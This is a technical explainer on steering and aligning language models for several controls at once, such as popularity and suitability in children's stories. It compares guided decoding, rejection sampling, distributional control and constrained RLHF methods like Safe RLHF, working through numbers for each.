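Tuning multiplies the reference model's probability of a finished story y by exp([r₁(y) + … + rₖ(y)]/β). The logarithm of this factor is a sum, so separately trained scorers can each compute one term.

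An unfinished story can end in many ways. The tuned model's probability of starting with a given fragment is the total probability of all the stories that start with it. This equals the reference model's probability of the fragment times the average of the same factor over the reference model's completions. The correct guide for a candidate token is therefore

log average of exp([r₁(y) + … + rₖ(y)]/β)

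where the average runs over completions that include the token. If each control has its own predictor, and every predictor is perfect, adding them gives

log average of exp(r₁(y)/β) + … + log average of exp(rₖ(y)/β)

These are different because the average of a product isn't generally the product of the averages. Expanding both to second order, the averages and the variances of the individual scores cancel, and what remains is

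correct guide − sum of separate guides ≈ (sum of the covariances of all pairs of scores)/β²

The approximation is exact if the scores are jointly normal. The covariance is positive when completions that score well on one control also tend to score well on the other, and negative when they tend to score badly on the other. Separate predictors miss this covariance, so they undervalue tokens that tend to lead to completions satisfying both controls and overvalue tokens that tend to lead to completions satisfying one at the expense of the other.

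The error grows quickly as steering gets stronger. Halving β doubles the influence of the average scores but quadruples the covariance term. The number of pairs also grows with the number of controls, from six pairs for four controls to 45 for ten. However, the covariance causes error only when it differs between candidate tokens. If it is the same after every candidate, it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

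Suppose the publisher's model starts a story with "Midnight" or "Grandma", with equal probability. After "Midnight", half the stories are popular with raters but too frightening to be suitable, and the other half are suitable but bore the raters, so each control succeeds half the time but the two never succeed together. After "Grandma", 30% of the stories are both popular and suitable, and the rest are neither.

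| Opening word | Raters like it | Suitable for a ten-year-old | Product of the two | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Midnight" | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| "Grandma" | 30% | 30% | 9% | 30% |

Without steering, 15% of stories satisfy both controls. Two perfect FUDGE-style predictors multiply the probability of "Midnight" by 0.25 and that of "Grandma" by 0.09, so the model chooses "Midnight" 74% of the time. If we steer only this word, the share of stories that satisfy both controls falls to about 8%. Choosing "Grandma" every time would have raised it to 30%.

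Once the model has written "Grandma", the predictors can steer the rest of the story to an ending that satisfies both controls. A story that starts with "Midnight" can't satisfy both, however it continues. Up to 26% of stories could therefore satisfy both controls, which is better than without steering, but correct steering would reach 100%.

The same reversal occurs with gentler steering. With a reward of 1 for each control passed and exp(1/β) = 9, as in the first section, the correct guide gives "Midnight" a probability of 26%, while the separate predictors give it 68%.

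Predicting each control's average final score, which can validly be summed across controls, still favours the wrong word, with totals of 1 for "Midnight" and 0.6 for "Grandma". No formula that uses only the separate predictions can always choose correctly. Suppose the popular stories after "Midnight" were exactly the suitable ones, and no story after "Grandma" was both popular and suitable. Every separate prediction would be the same as before, but "Midnight" would now be the right choice, with a joint rate of 50% against 0%.

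MOD has a related error. To second order, multiplying two tuned models token by token overstates the correct log guide by

w₁w₂ × variance of (r₁ − r₂)/(2β²)

This is never negative, and it is largest when the completions do well on one control at the expense of the other. In the example, with equal weights and exp(1/β) = 9, each tuned model has learned a factor of 5 for "Midnight" and 3.4 for "Grandma", and combining the models leaves these factors unchanged. The correct factors for the combined target are 3 and 3.4. MOD gives the correct factor for "Grandma", where the two scores always agree, but overestimates the factor for "Midnight" by enough to reverse the choice.

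A single predictor can learn the correlation if a developer trains it on sample stories labeled by whether they pass every control. It would learn 0% for "Midnight" and 30% for "Grandma". Yang and Klein call a single predictor the obvious approach to the couplets, but they used three, partly to demonstrate that separate ones can be combined. A single predictor must be retrained whenever one control changes, and it may have few successes to learn from if stories rarely pass every control.

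### Attributes that overlap

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) object to plain addition for a different reason in *Palette of Language Models*. A model prompted to use a child's tone also tends to be informal, so adding its log-probabilities to those of a model prompted for formal replies weakens the formality. Their formula multiplies each model's log-probability by a coefficient that changes from token to token, and adds a small term for the probability of not choosing the token.

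To test it, the researchers had Llama 2 7B continue film reviews using two prompts that overlapped on purpose. One asked for non-toxic text with slightly negative sentiment, and the other asked for very positive sentiment. The average sentiment score was 0.556 with their formula, 0.533 with plain addition and 0.442 with the union operation. When they reversed the sentiments, their formula beat plain addition by 0.013. When they added a third prompt, for a child's tone with some negative sentiment, the advantage was similar, at roughly 0.02 to 0.03.

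These gains are small, and the results for the overlapping prompts cover sentiment and fluency but not toxicity, so we don't know how many texts satisfied both requests. The formula also addresses only part of the problem. It measures overlap using only the models' next-token predictions, so it can't distinguish the original "Midnight" and "Grandma" case from the reversed one.

### Exact predictions from a simpler model

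Even for a single control, predicting the end of a text is difficult. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) replaces the learned prediction with an exact calculation in a hidden Markov model, a simpler language model that moves among a fixed number of hidden states (4,096 in the experiments). The current state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state, so a computer can work backwards from the end of the text and sum over every possible continuation.

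The researchers trained this simpler model to imitate GPT-2 Large, using 10 million samples of its output. That took about 20 hours on one graphics card, mostly to generate the samples. Each new control then needed only a new classifier, which took seconds to train.

The calculation works only if the classifier is *factorised*, meaning it gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed weight and multiplies the weights of the tokens in the text. Such a classifier ignores word order and context. To see how much this matters, Weng and colleagues compared a factorised classifier with a neural network trained to match the same scores. The table gives the cross-entropy loss (lower is better).

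| Attribute | Factorised classifier | Neural classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.386 | 0.007 |
| Politics | 0.0064 | 0.0003 |

The factorised classifier fits much worse, but TRACE still steers well. With GPT-2 Large, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 25.4% to 2.6%, matching a version tuned with DPO. Generation took only about 10% longer. Weng and colleagues conclude that looking ahead exactly with a crude classifier can work better than looking ahead roughly with a good one. Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, supplied both the training and test scores, which may make the result look better than it is. Toxicity also depends heavily on particular words. A story about hiding in an old refrigerator is dangerous although every word in it is harmless, and a factorised classifier would probably miss it.

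TRACE could in principle account for the correlation between two controls. Multiplying two factorised classifiers' weights token by token gives another factorised classifier, whose average over all continuations includes the covariance under the simpler model. A developer who instead predicts each control separately and multiplies the two predictions loses the covariance. Weng and colleagues describe both procedures as if interchangeable. In one version of their test they strengthened only the prediction for politics, which requires keeping the two predictions separate.

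That test asked for text that was political and non-toxic.

| Steering | Prompts with at least one toxic text | Average political score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 0.169 |
| Non-toxic only | 2.6% | 0.168 |
| Political only | 24.4% | 0.333 |
| Both | 2.7% | 0.344 |
| Both, with a strengthened political prediction | 2.4% | 0.516 |

Steering for both controls at once did about as well on each as steering for that control alone. But steering for one hardly changed the other, and Weng and colleagues found no significant negative correlation between the two in the test dataset. The test therefore shows that the method can combine controls that barely interact. Weng and colleagues also measured each control separately, so their results don't show how often an output satisfied both.

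### A comparison under equal conditions

Researchers usually test steering methods with prompts and classifiers they choose themselves. Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran 12 systems on the same four sets of prompts and scored them with the same classifiers. They could compare eight of the new scores with the original papers' scores on the same prompts. Five of the new scores were lower, and one, for control of a single sentiment, fell from 95.4% to 50.5%.

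Five of the systems could control sentiment and topic together. Prior CTG and Multi CTG are fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, PPLM steers GPT-2 with gradients, and the other two are larger models that were only given instructions. As in the QLoRA study, three classifiers voted on each control. The product column shows the joint success rate expected if success on one control were independent of success on the other.

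| System | Sentiment right | Topic right | Product | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 51.7% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 87.6% | 55.7% | 48.8% | 48.4% |
| Falcon 40B | 67.9% | 40.7% | 27.6% | 29.3% |
| Multi CTG | 50.1% | 24.9% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

For the three best systems, the two success rates average 72–75%, but only 48–54% of texts satisfied both controls. The study describes PPLM as the best on the joint measure, although Prior CTG scores slightly higher in the study's table. PPLM's result is also hard to compare with the others because the topics it offered matched only one of the four in the test, science and technology, and all the systems did best on that topic in the separate test of topic control. PPLM was also slow, taking 14.6 seconds per text, while Llama 2, a model about 200 times its size, took 1.9.

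The joint rates are close to the products of the separate rates, so the success of one control was nearly independent of the other. The QLoRA modules' joint rates were lower than the products, but their separate rates came from different texts. The joint rates here are low mainly because the separate rates are low. When Prior CTG controlled only one attribute, it got the sentiment right in 92.4% of texts and the topic right in 82.7%.

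Separate predictors could still fail for sentiment and topic, because two controls can look almost independent overall and yet be correlated after a particular opening. In the story example, each control holds in 40% of unsteered stories, so independence would give a joint rate of 16%, and the actual rate is 15%. The negative correlation after "Midnight" and the positive one after "Grandma" nearly cancel, but the predictors still choose the wrong word. A proper test would have the reference model complete each of a set of unfinished texts many times, then compare the joint rate for each text with the product of the two separate rates. None of these studies reports such a test. Even the newest models in the comparison date from 2023, and current models may follow a request for both attributes much better.

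### Writing the whole story first

The publisher can avoid predictions by using *rejection sampling*, which means discarding every finished story that fails a control and having the model write another. The accepted stories follow exactly the reference model's distribution restricted to stories that pass every control. Correlations between the controls are handled automatically because every scorer scores the same finished text.

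The cost depends on the joint satisfaction rate. If 10% of stories pass every control, as in the first section's table, the model needs ten tries on average. There is a 35% chance that all ten fail, and it takes 44 tries to have a 99% chance of at least one success. The model can write these stories in parallel, so the child doesn't have to wait 44 times as long, but the publisher still pays for the computing.

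The average of ten tries also depends on every prompt having the same 10% joint rate. If the rate were 19% for half the prompts and 1% for the other half, the overall rate would still be 10%, but the average number of tries would be 53. If the model never wrote an acceptable answer to a prompt, sampling would never stop, so the publisher needs a limit on tries and something to show the child when the model reaches it.

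Rejection sampling can also reproduce the less strict target that comes from tuning for a sum of scores. If that target multiplies a story's probability by 9 for each control it passes, the publisher would accept every story that passes both controls, one in nine of those that pass only one, and one in 81 of those that pass neither. For the stories in the first section's table, each accepted story takes 5.3 tries on average, and 53% of accepted stories satisfy both controls.

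Repeated sampling also gives the scorers more chances to make mistakes. Suppose that 10% of stories are acceptable and the scorers pass all of them, but also pass 2% of the unacceptable ones. Of every 1,000 stories, they pass 100 acceptable ones and 18 unacceptable ones, so 15% of the stories the child sees are unacceptable.

Yang and Klein describe rejection sampling as possible in principle but potentially very inefficient. In their couplet experiment, unsteered GPT-2 completed none of the 154 couplets correctly, so sampling until one succeeded could take a very long time. Steering raised the success rate to 44%, at which a correct line would take just over two tries on average if every line had the same chance. It therefore makes sense to combine steering with rejection sampling when steering raises the joint success rate. In the "Midnight" example, steering only the opening word would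 lower that rate, raising the average number of tries from 6.7 to 12.6.

A closely related method, best-of-K, writes K responses and keeps the one with the highest total score. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* cites a proof that this comes close to sampling from the ideal tuned model. The user can't see anything until all K responses are finished. Choosing between short blocks shows the first part much sooner, but each choice depends on a prediction about unfinished text, so adding up separate predictors for the controls again leaves out their covariance.

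## Can all the controls be solved for jointly, as constraints?

A weighted sum asks the publisher to choose weights, but the publisher is more likely to know what result it wants, such as 80% of stories liked by raters and 80% suitable for a ten-year-old. Constrained methods start from those levels and work out the weights. Some look for the model that reaches every stated level while staying as close as possible to the reference model. Others maximise one reward and set limits on the remaining controls. Both lead to the same form:

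model(y) proportional to reference(y) × exp(λ₁f₁(y) + … + λₖfₖ(y))

Here fᵢ(y) is a response's score on control i, and λᵢ is the weight on that control. Tuning for a weighted sum gives the same formula, but the developer picks the λs in advance, whereas a constrained method has to find them jointly.

### Why separate weights miss their targets

In the first section's table, control A is that raters like the story, and control B is that it suits a ten-year-old. Reaching 80% on either control alone takes a multiplier of 4 on the probability of every story that passes it. A publisher who applies both multipliers at once gets only 65% on each control. The table below compares this result with jointly fitted multipliers and adds a case in which the two controls tend to succeed together.

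| Reference model's stories (both / A only / B only / neither) | Multiplier for each control | Pass A | Pass B | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 40 / 40 / 10 | 4, fitted separately | 65% | 65% | 33% |
| 10 / 40 / 40 / 10 | 12.3, fitted jointly | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 40 / 10 / 10 / 40 | 4, fitted separately | 89% | 89% | 84% |
| 40 / 10 / 10 / 40 | 2.4, fitted jointly | 80% | 80% | 72% |

When most of the popular stories are unsuitable, each multiplier partly cancels the other's effect, so both must be larger than if they were fitted separately. When the popular stories are mostly suitable, each multiplier also helps meet the other control's target, so separately fitted multipliers overshoot. Fitting them separately gives exactly the right values only if the controls are independent. The joint fit therefore depends on how often the controls succeed in the same story, which can't be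 determined from the two pass rates alone. A method expresses a correlation between controls when its weights change with how often they succeed together.

As the section on forgetting showed, a small increase in one control's weight moves its own average in proportion to its variance, and the other control's average in proportion to their covariance. For the 10/40/40/10 table, the variance of each control is 0.25 and the covariance is −0.15. To raise both averages by 0.30, the λs must roughly satisfy two equations at once:

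0.25λ₁ − 0.15λ₂ = 0.30

−0.15λ₁ + 0.25λ₂ = 0.30

Solving the equations gives 3 for each λ, or 1.2 if the covariance is ignored. This approximation is inaccurate for a change as large as 30 percentage points. The exact values, which are the logarithms of the multipliers, are 2.5 with the covariance and 1.4 without it. With k controls there are k such equations, and every pair of controls contributes a covariance.

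### Setting an average level for every control

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) lets a developer name any measurable features of a text and state the average each should have. The developer might ask that every text be about sport and that half of them mention a female character. The paper's method, Generation with Distributional Control, aims for the output distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model among all those with the required averages.

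A short argument shows why this distribution has the exponential form. Suppose p has that form and also has the required averages. The logarithm of p/reference is then a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so its average is the same under every distribution c that meets the requirements. It follows that

KL(c ‖ reference) = KL(c ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ reference)

and every other c is further from the reference model than p is. The theorem assumes that at least one distribution meets the requirements, that texts have a maximum length, and that the original model gives every possible text some probability. If a requirement is 100%, no finite λ is enough. The exact solution then gives failing texts zero probability, and large finite weights come as close to it as the developer likes.

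To find the λs, the researchers draw a large sample of texts from the original model and score each one on every feature. They start with a guess for the λs and weight each text by exp(λ₁f₁ + … + λₖfₖ). The weighted averages of the scores estimate the feature levels in the target distribution. Gradient descent then adjusts the λs until these estimates are close to the stated levels. Because each text is scored on every feature, the estimates account for correlations between features. This step doesn't require training a language model.

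The sample must contain enough texts of the wanted kind. If no sampled text has a feature, no choice of λs can produce it. At the jointly fitted multipliers in the table above, a story that passes both controls has 152 times the weight of one that fails both, so 100 sampled stories provide only about as much information as 26 equally weighted ones.

The λs define the target but don't provide a model that can generate text from it. The next stage trains a network to imitate the target, using texts generated by another model, the proposal. Training raises the probability of each text in proportion to its weight in the target divided by its probability under the proposal. The division corrects for texts that the proposal generates too often. The proposal starts as the original model, and the network replaces it whenever the network is closer to the target than the current proposal.

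Training a model to imitate a distribution gives different results from training it to maximize a score. When Khalifa and colleagues asked for very positive text, two sentences made up 80% of the 10,000 samples from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and both satisfied the classifier. The texts they show from their own method, which imitates a distribution, each appeared only once. Across 17 requirements of this kind, the reinforcement-learning baseline satisfied the requirement slightly more often than their method but wrote less varied text.

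The researchers then tried to correct the balance of a GPT-2 model that wrote biographies. The table shows three of their six experiments. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for a few entries.

| Requested together | Feature | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
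| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sport | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Gender and science | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

One training run moved all four professions towards their targets, more reliably than separate weights would have. But every large increase fell short. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the difficulty of training a network to match the target. The fitting stage may also contribute, because it stops once the squared errors total less than 0.01, which allows a single feature to be off by almost 10 percentage points. The profession targets were also extreme. They add up to 100%, so if no biography counts towards two professions, they leave no room for the 57% of original biographies outside these four professions.

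The target in the last experiment was for half of all texts to be about women scientists. The two final averages only narrow the actual share to between 3.5% and 28.8%.

### Maximising one reward within limits on the others

The other family keeps the usual RLHF objective and adds conditions. The developer maximises the average reward r minus β times the KL divergence, subject to the average of each other score gⱼ being at least some level bⱼ. A *Lagrange multiplier* λⱼ sets the penalty for falling short of each level. With the multipliers fixed, this is ordinary tuning for r + λ₁g₁ + … + λₖgₖ, so the solution has the same exponential form, with a weight of 1/β on r and λⱼ/β on each gⱼ. At the right multipliers, every condition holds, and the multiplier is zero for any score whose average is above its minimum. Methods that set the average level itself, rather than a minimum, can also require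 a negative weight to bring an attribute down.

Suppose the publisher maximises popularity, at the β of about 0.46 from the first section, and requires 80% of stories to be suitable. Without the requirement, 90% are popular but only 26% are suitable. The method can start with a weight of zero on suitability, find the best model for that weight, and then raise the weight by the shortfall from 80%, which is 0.54 in the first round. Repeating this raises the weight to 0.80, then 0.93, and it eventually settles at 1.11. At that weight, 80% of stories are suitable, 75% are popular and 55% are both. The final weight is also the rate at which the objective would improve if the requirement were relaxed, about 0.011 for one percentage point.

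*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to language models. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between workers was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

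The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings. For safety, they trained a *cost model*, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Its training adds to the usual comparison loss a second loss that pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below. Zero therefore becomes the threshold between safe and unsafe, which comparisons alone can't provide. The threshold isn't very reliable, since the cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round of training but only 85.9% in the third.

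Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a harmfulness score of at most zero. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead and added an adjustable margin to make the limit stricter. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating a multiplier that sets how much safety counts relative to helpfulness. The multiplier rises when the average score is too high and falls once the model is safe enough.

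The researchers applied the method to Alpaca-7B three times, collecting new answers and retraining both scorers in each round. On their evaluation prompts, human labellers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means it would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged the comparisons, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

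These improvements were large for 2023, but they came from the whole procedure. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that drew out harmful answers and added them to the training. A comparison with seven fixed cost weights, from 0.01 to 100, is better evidence for the multiplier itself. Very high and very low weights improved one control at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

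In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would define the same target. The advantage must therefore come from finding a good weight or from changing the weight during training. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it tested no fixed weights between 2 and 5, where a better one might lie.

### How much of each score is worth having

A limit is useful only if the developer knows where to set it. Reward models are imperfect substitutes for human judgement, so beyond some point a higher score goes with worse text. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied where that point lies when there are two rewards.

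They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the reply's wording matched a human reply. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as giving information or asking a question. They judged the results by averaging several other measures of the wording's quality and variety, instead of using human ratings.

When they trained the model for either reward alone, with no KL penalty, this evaluation first rose and then fell. They call the reward score at which it starts to fall the *proxy point*. They then fitted a surface predicting the evaluation from both rewards, and it peaked at different scores from the two proxy points. They attribute the difference to the correlation between the rewards. If replies with familiar wording also tend to have the right intent, training for one reward changes the other too, and the best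 stopping point for one depends on the level of the other.

Moskovitz and colleagues' most successful method holds each reward exactly at its joint proxy point and minimises the KL divergence from the original model. Khalifa and colleagues pose the same mathematical problem, but Moskovitz and colleagues solve it using reinforcement learning, with multipliers that change during training. Over five training runs, this gave better evaluation results than fixed weights, even though they had used as many preliminary runs to choose the fixed weights as to find the proxy points. Setting the target reward levels 10% higher or lower gave worse results. Targets taken from the joint surface gave better results than targets found for each reward separately.

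The study supports setting the levels jointly, but it used only one pair of rewards, so it doesn't show how the stopping point would change with the strength of the correlation. The method also needs some access to the true measure of quality to find where the scores stop being useful. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single learned reward model, repeated the search several times and kept the most conservative level. This caution would make sense if a single search doesn't locate the point reliably.

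### Finding the multipliers before tuning

Every change to the multipliers gives the language model a new goal, which makes training expensive and can make it unstable. Huang and colleagues avoid this by finding the multipliers first, with a method called one-shot dualisation. Write hⱼ for a response's score on control j minus the required level. For any given multipliers, the best possible value of the penalised objective is

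D(λ) = β × average over prompts of log(average of exp([r + λ₁h₁ + … + λₖhₖ]/β))

where the inner average runs over the reference model's responses. The right multipliers are the non-negative ones that make D smallest. D is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. Its slope in the direction of λⱼ is the amount by which the tuned model's average on control j would exceed the required level. Its curvature is the matrix of covariances between the controls, divided by β. The search therefore solves a more exact version of the simultaneous equations above.

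A developer can estimate D from a scored sample of the reference model's responses. The only unknowns are the multipliers, one for each control. The same sample works for different values of β and different limits. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 prompts and samples of 128 responses. After finding the multipliers, the developer tunes the language model once with a fixed reward. The procedure closely resembles the two stages of Generation with Distributional Control, except that it handles prompts, keeps a main reward and treats the required levels as minimums.

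The proof that these multipliers solve the original problem assumes that some model exceeds every required level. Suppose the reference model never writes a story that is both popular and suitable. The two pass rates then add up to at most 100%, so no tuned model can reach 80% on both, and the multipliers grow without limit. The results on how quickly the search finds the multipliers also assume that safety scores are bounded. The multipliers are unique only if the controls don't duplicate one another, because when two scorers are identical, only the sum of their multipliers matters.

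The strongest assumption is that tuning can produce any output distribution. A real network may not reach the target distribution, and fixed multipliers don't adjust to correct the shortfall. The developer has to measure the finished model and tune it again if it violates a constraint.

Limits can also replace weights when a model learns directly from comparisons. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025), the MOPO algorithm learns from an existing set of preferences, maximising one chosen objective subject to adjustable lower bounds on the others. In the thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (December 2025), Agnihotri describes MOPO as an iterative algorithm with closed-form updates that can handle models with billions of parameters.

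In theory, lower bounds on the secondary controls can pick out any point on the Pareto front, including any that fixed weights miss. The bounds are set to the point's own levels on those controls. A model that met them and did better on the primary objective would be at least as good on every control and better on one, so the original point could not have been on the front.

Lagrange multipliers lose this advantage because they turn the problem back into a weighted sum. The thesis tests MOPO in experiments but leaves a rigorous theory to later work, so MOPO has no convergence proof like the one Huang and colleagues give for their multipliers.

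### When the model and the multipliers keep chasing each other

Methods that update the model and the multipliers at the same time can oscillate. If too few stories are suitable, the multiplier rises. By the time the model meets the limit, the multiplier may be too high, so the model becomes overcautious. The multiplier then falls too far, and too few stories are suitable again. Standard theory guarantees only that the average of all the models visited during training approaches the solution, but a developer deploys the last model, which may be at a bad point in the cycle. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method.

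*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a small example in which a model chooses between two responses. One earns a reward of 1, but the model may choose it at most 30% of the time. The reference model already chooses it 30% of the time, and β is 0.05. The best solution is to leave the reference model unchanged, with a multiplier of 1 that exactly cancels the reward. Small errors in the multiplier change the best model a lot. At 0.9 it would choose the response 76% of the time, and at 1.1 only 5%. In the paper's simulation, ordinary updates never settled.

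Their optimistic method updates the model and the multiplier using a prediction of where each is heading. For the multiplier, the version in their experiments doubles the latest gradient and subtracts the previous one. If the shortfall was 30 percentage points at the last step and is 10 now, the method updates the multiplier as if the model were already 10 points above the limit. The multiplier therefore starts to fall before the model reaches the limit, which reduces the overshoot.

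The strongest theorem is that the last model approaches the exact solution at a geometric rate. Like the proof for one-shot dualisation, it assumes that some model exceeds every limit and that tuning can produce any output distribution. It also assumes that all the rewards are bounded and that the reference model gives every allowed response at least some minimum probability. This minimum must be extremely small for responses of realistic length, because the total probability is divided among so many of them.

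For networks with a limited set of parameters, Li, Ju and Shroff prove only that the last model comes within some distance of the solution, which depends on the error in each training step and on the minimum probability. The proof assumes that some network in the allowed set satisfies every constraint with some margin, that log-probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and that the average error of each update is bounded. It shows that approximation errors needn't bring the oscillations back, but it doesn't establish how close a given language model will get to the solution.

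The researchers tested the method on Alpaca-7B with the scorers from *Safe RLHF*. The optimistic version met the safety limit and kept a competitive reward, while ordinary updates ended with worse safety. They deliberately chose large step sizes that make ordinary updates unstable, so the test doesn't show how much a developer with well-chosen step sizes would gain from the method. The tested algorithm also used the prediction only for the multiplier and updated the model with an ordinary reinforcement-learning step, whereas the proofs cover predictions for both and a different kind of step.

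*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of a changing multiplier. In theory, a large enough fixed penalty on the average shortfall gives the same solution as the best multiplier. In the publisher's example, any penalty above 1.11 would be large enough. Unlike a fixed weight on the score, the penalty no longer applies once the model meets the limit. But the developer must still choose its size without knowing the best multiplier, and a very large penalty makes the objective change abruptly at the limit.

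### Averages and individual answers

Even a perfect solution to these problems satisfies only the constraints the developer wrote down. In the 10/40/40/10 table, 80% of stories pass each control, but only about 60% pass both, which is almost the lowest joint rate that two 80% averages allow. Stories that pass only one control are common in the reference model, so using many of them raises the averages with the least change from that model.

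A publisher that cares about the joint satisfaction rate can define "passes every control" as a single score and set a minimum for it. In this table, requiring 95% takes a KL divergence of 2.0, compared with 0.8 for the two 80% averages. Requiring 100% takes only slightly more, 2.3, and gives the same distribution as rejection sampling.

Stricter separate limits have a similar effect. If 97.5% of stories pass each of two controls, at least 95% must pass both. With the publisher's four controls, each would need a pass rate of 98.75% to give the same guarantee. Such limits are useful only if the scorers are accurate enough. A cost model that misclassifies one answer in seven can't be used to verify a failure rate of one in eighty.

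The gap can be worse when a limit applies to an average of graded harm scores, as in *Safe RLHF*, because very safe answers can offset a dangerous one. For example, one answer scoring +6 and three scoring −2 average zero. The average also runs over prompts. Suppose half the prompts are harmless and the model's answers to them score −5, while all its answers to risky prompts score +3. The average is −1, which meets the limit, although every answer to a risky prompt is unsafe.

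Dai and colleagues originally required every answer to have a cost of at most zero, which rules out both kinds of compensation. In the publisher's example, requiring all stories to be suitable, instead of 80%, lowers the share that are popular from 75% to 69% but raises the share that are both suitable and popular from 55% to 69%. A trained network still won't reach such a target exactly. Khalifa and colleagues set a target of 100% in four biography experiments and got between 75% and 93%. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after generation.

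*Risk-aware alignment* focuses on rare, severe failures, a middle course between limiting the average cost and limiting the cost of every answer. Suppose every story from one model has a cost of −1, while another model's stories have a cost of −1.2 in 99% of cases and 18.8 in the other 1%. Both models average −1, but the worst 1% of the second model's stories are disastrous. A developer can instead limit the average cost of the worst 1%, a measure called *conditional value at risk*. The solution still has the exponential form, but each response's penalty is now proportional to max(cost − t, 0), where t is a threshold that the method chooses along with the multiplier. All stories below the threshold have zero penalty, so making ordinary stories even safer can't offset a severe failure.

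*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF that replace its limit on average cost. One, HC-RLHF, requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, which addresses the risk that a model passes its tests by luck. For example, a model that fails on 1% of answers has a 5% chance of having no failures in a test of 300 answers.

The other, RAD, uses a condition on the whole distribution of costs, called stochastic dominance. In its standard form, the tuned model's outputs must not exceed any given cost more often than a comparison model's outputs do. The model with the 1% of disastrous stories would fail this condition against the model whose stories all have a cost of −1, although their average costs are equal.

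Conditions on the tail need much more data than conditions on the average. In a sample of 1,000 stories, only ten belong to the worst 1%, and a severe failure that happens once in 10,000 stories will usually be missing. The cost model must also assign the failure a high cost. If it gives the story about hiding in an old refrigerator a low cost, that story is not in the tail, and the method does nothing to make it rarer.

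## Can one model cover many different balances between controls?

The constrained methods find one set of weights for one set of targets, but the publisher may need several sets of weights. A bedtime version of the story-writing assistant should put nearly all the weight on suitability, while a version for a school writing club could give more weight to what readers enjoy. Each set of weights defines a different target distribution, so the direct approach is to tune a separate model for each. If the weights vary in steps of 10%, this requires 11 models for two controls and 286 for the publisher's four.

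Developers can avoid most of the work of tuning a separate model for each balance by averaging the parameters of a few models, each tuned for one control, or by tuning a single model that takes the controls' weights in its prompt.

### A family of models, one for each weight

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, made each member of such a family cheaper to train. Their method is MODPO, the weighted form of DPO that appeared earlier in the tests of conflict prediction. Suppose control 1 has weight w and control 2 has weight 1 − w. Rearranging the formula for the tuned model gives

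w × r₁ + (1 − w) × r₂ = β log(model/reference) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Zhou and colleagues solve this for r₁ and substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons made under control 1. The prompt term cancels, as it does in DPO, and the loss for each pair is

−log σ([βd − (1 − w)m]/w)

Here d is how much tuning has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The margin m is the preferred response's score on control 2 minus the rejected response's. When w is 1, this is ordinary DPO.

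Suppose raters prefer a dark story to a gentle one, the suitability scorer gives the dark story 2 points less, and w is 0.5. At the start of training d is 0, so the loss is −log σ(2), about 0.13, and the training step pushes the model only weakly towards the dark story. If the preferred story were 2 points more suitable, the loss would be 2.13 and the push towards it 7.4 times as strong.

The scorer for control 2 needs training only once and can be reused for every weight. Zhou and colleagues prove that MODPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF with a weighted sum of rewards, and they report results at least as good as RLHF's with a third of the computing. But each new weight still needs its own training run.

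Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether a few models, each trained at a different weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness, can also cover the weights in between. They tuned Alpaca-7B at six weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For a weight in between, *nearest-model selection* uses the model with the closest weight, and *parameter merging* averages the adapters of the two neighbouring models. For comparison, they also trained models directly at five of the weights in between. They scored the answers with the helpfulness and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. Each cell below gives helpfulness, then cost, and a lower cost is safer.

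| Weight on helpfulness | Trained directly | Merged | Next lower weight | Next higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22; 2.53 | −0.90; −0.29 | −2.24; −2.37 | 0.99; 2.10 |
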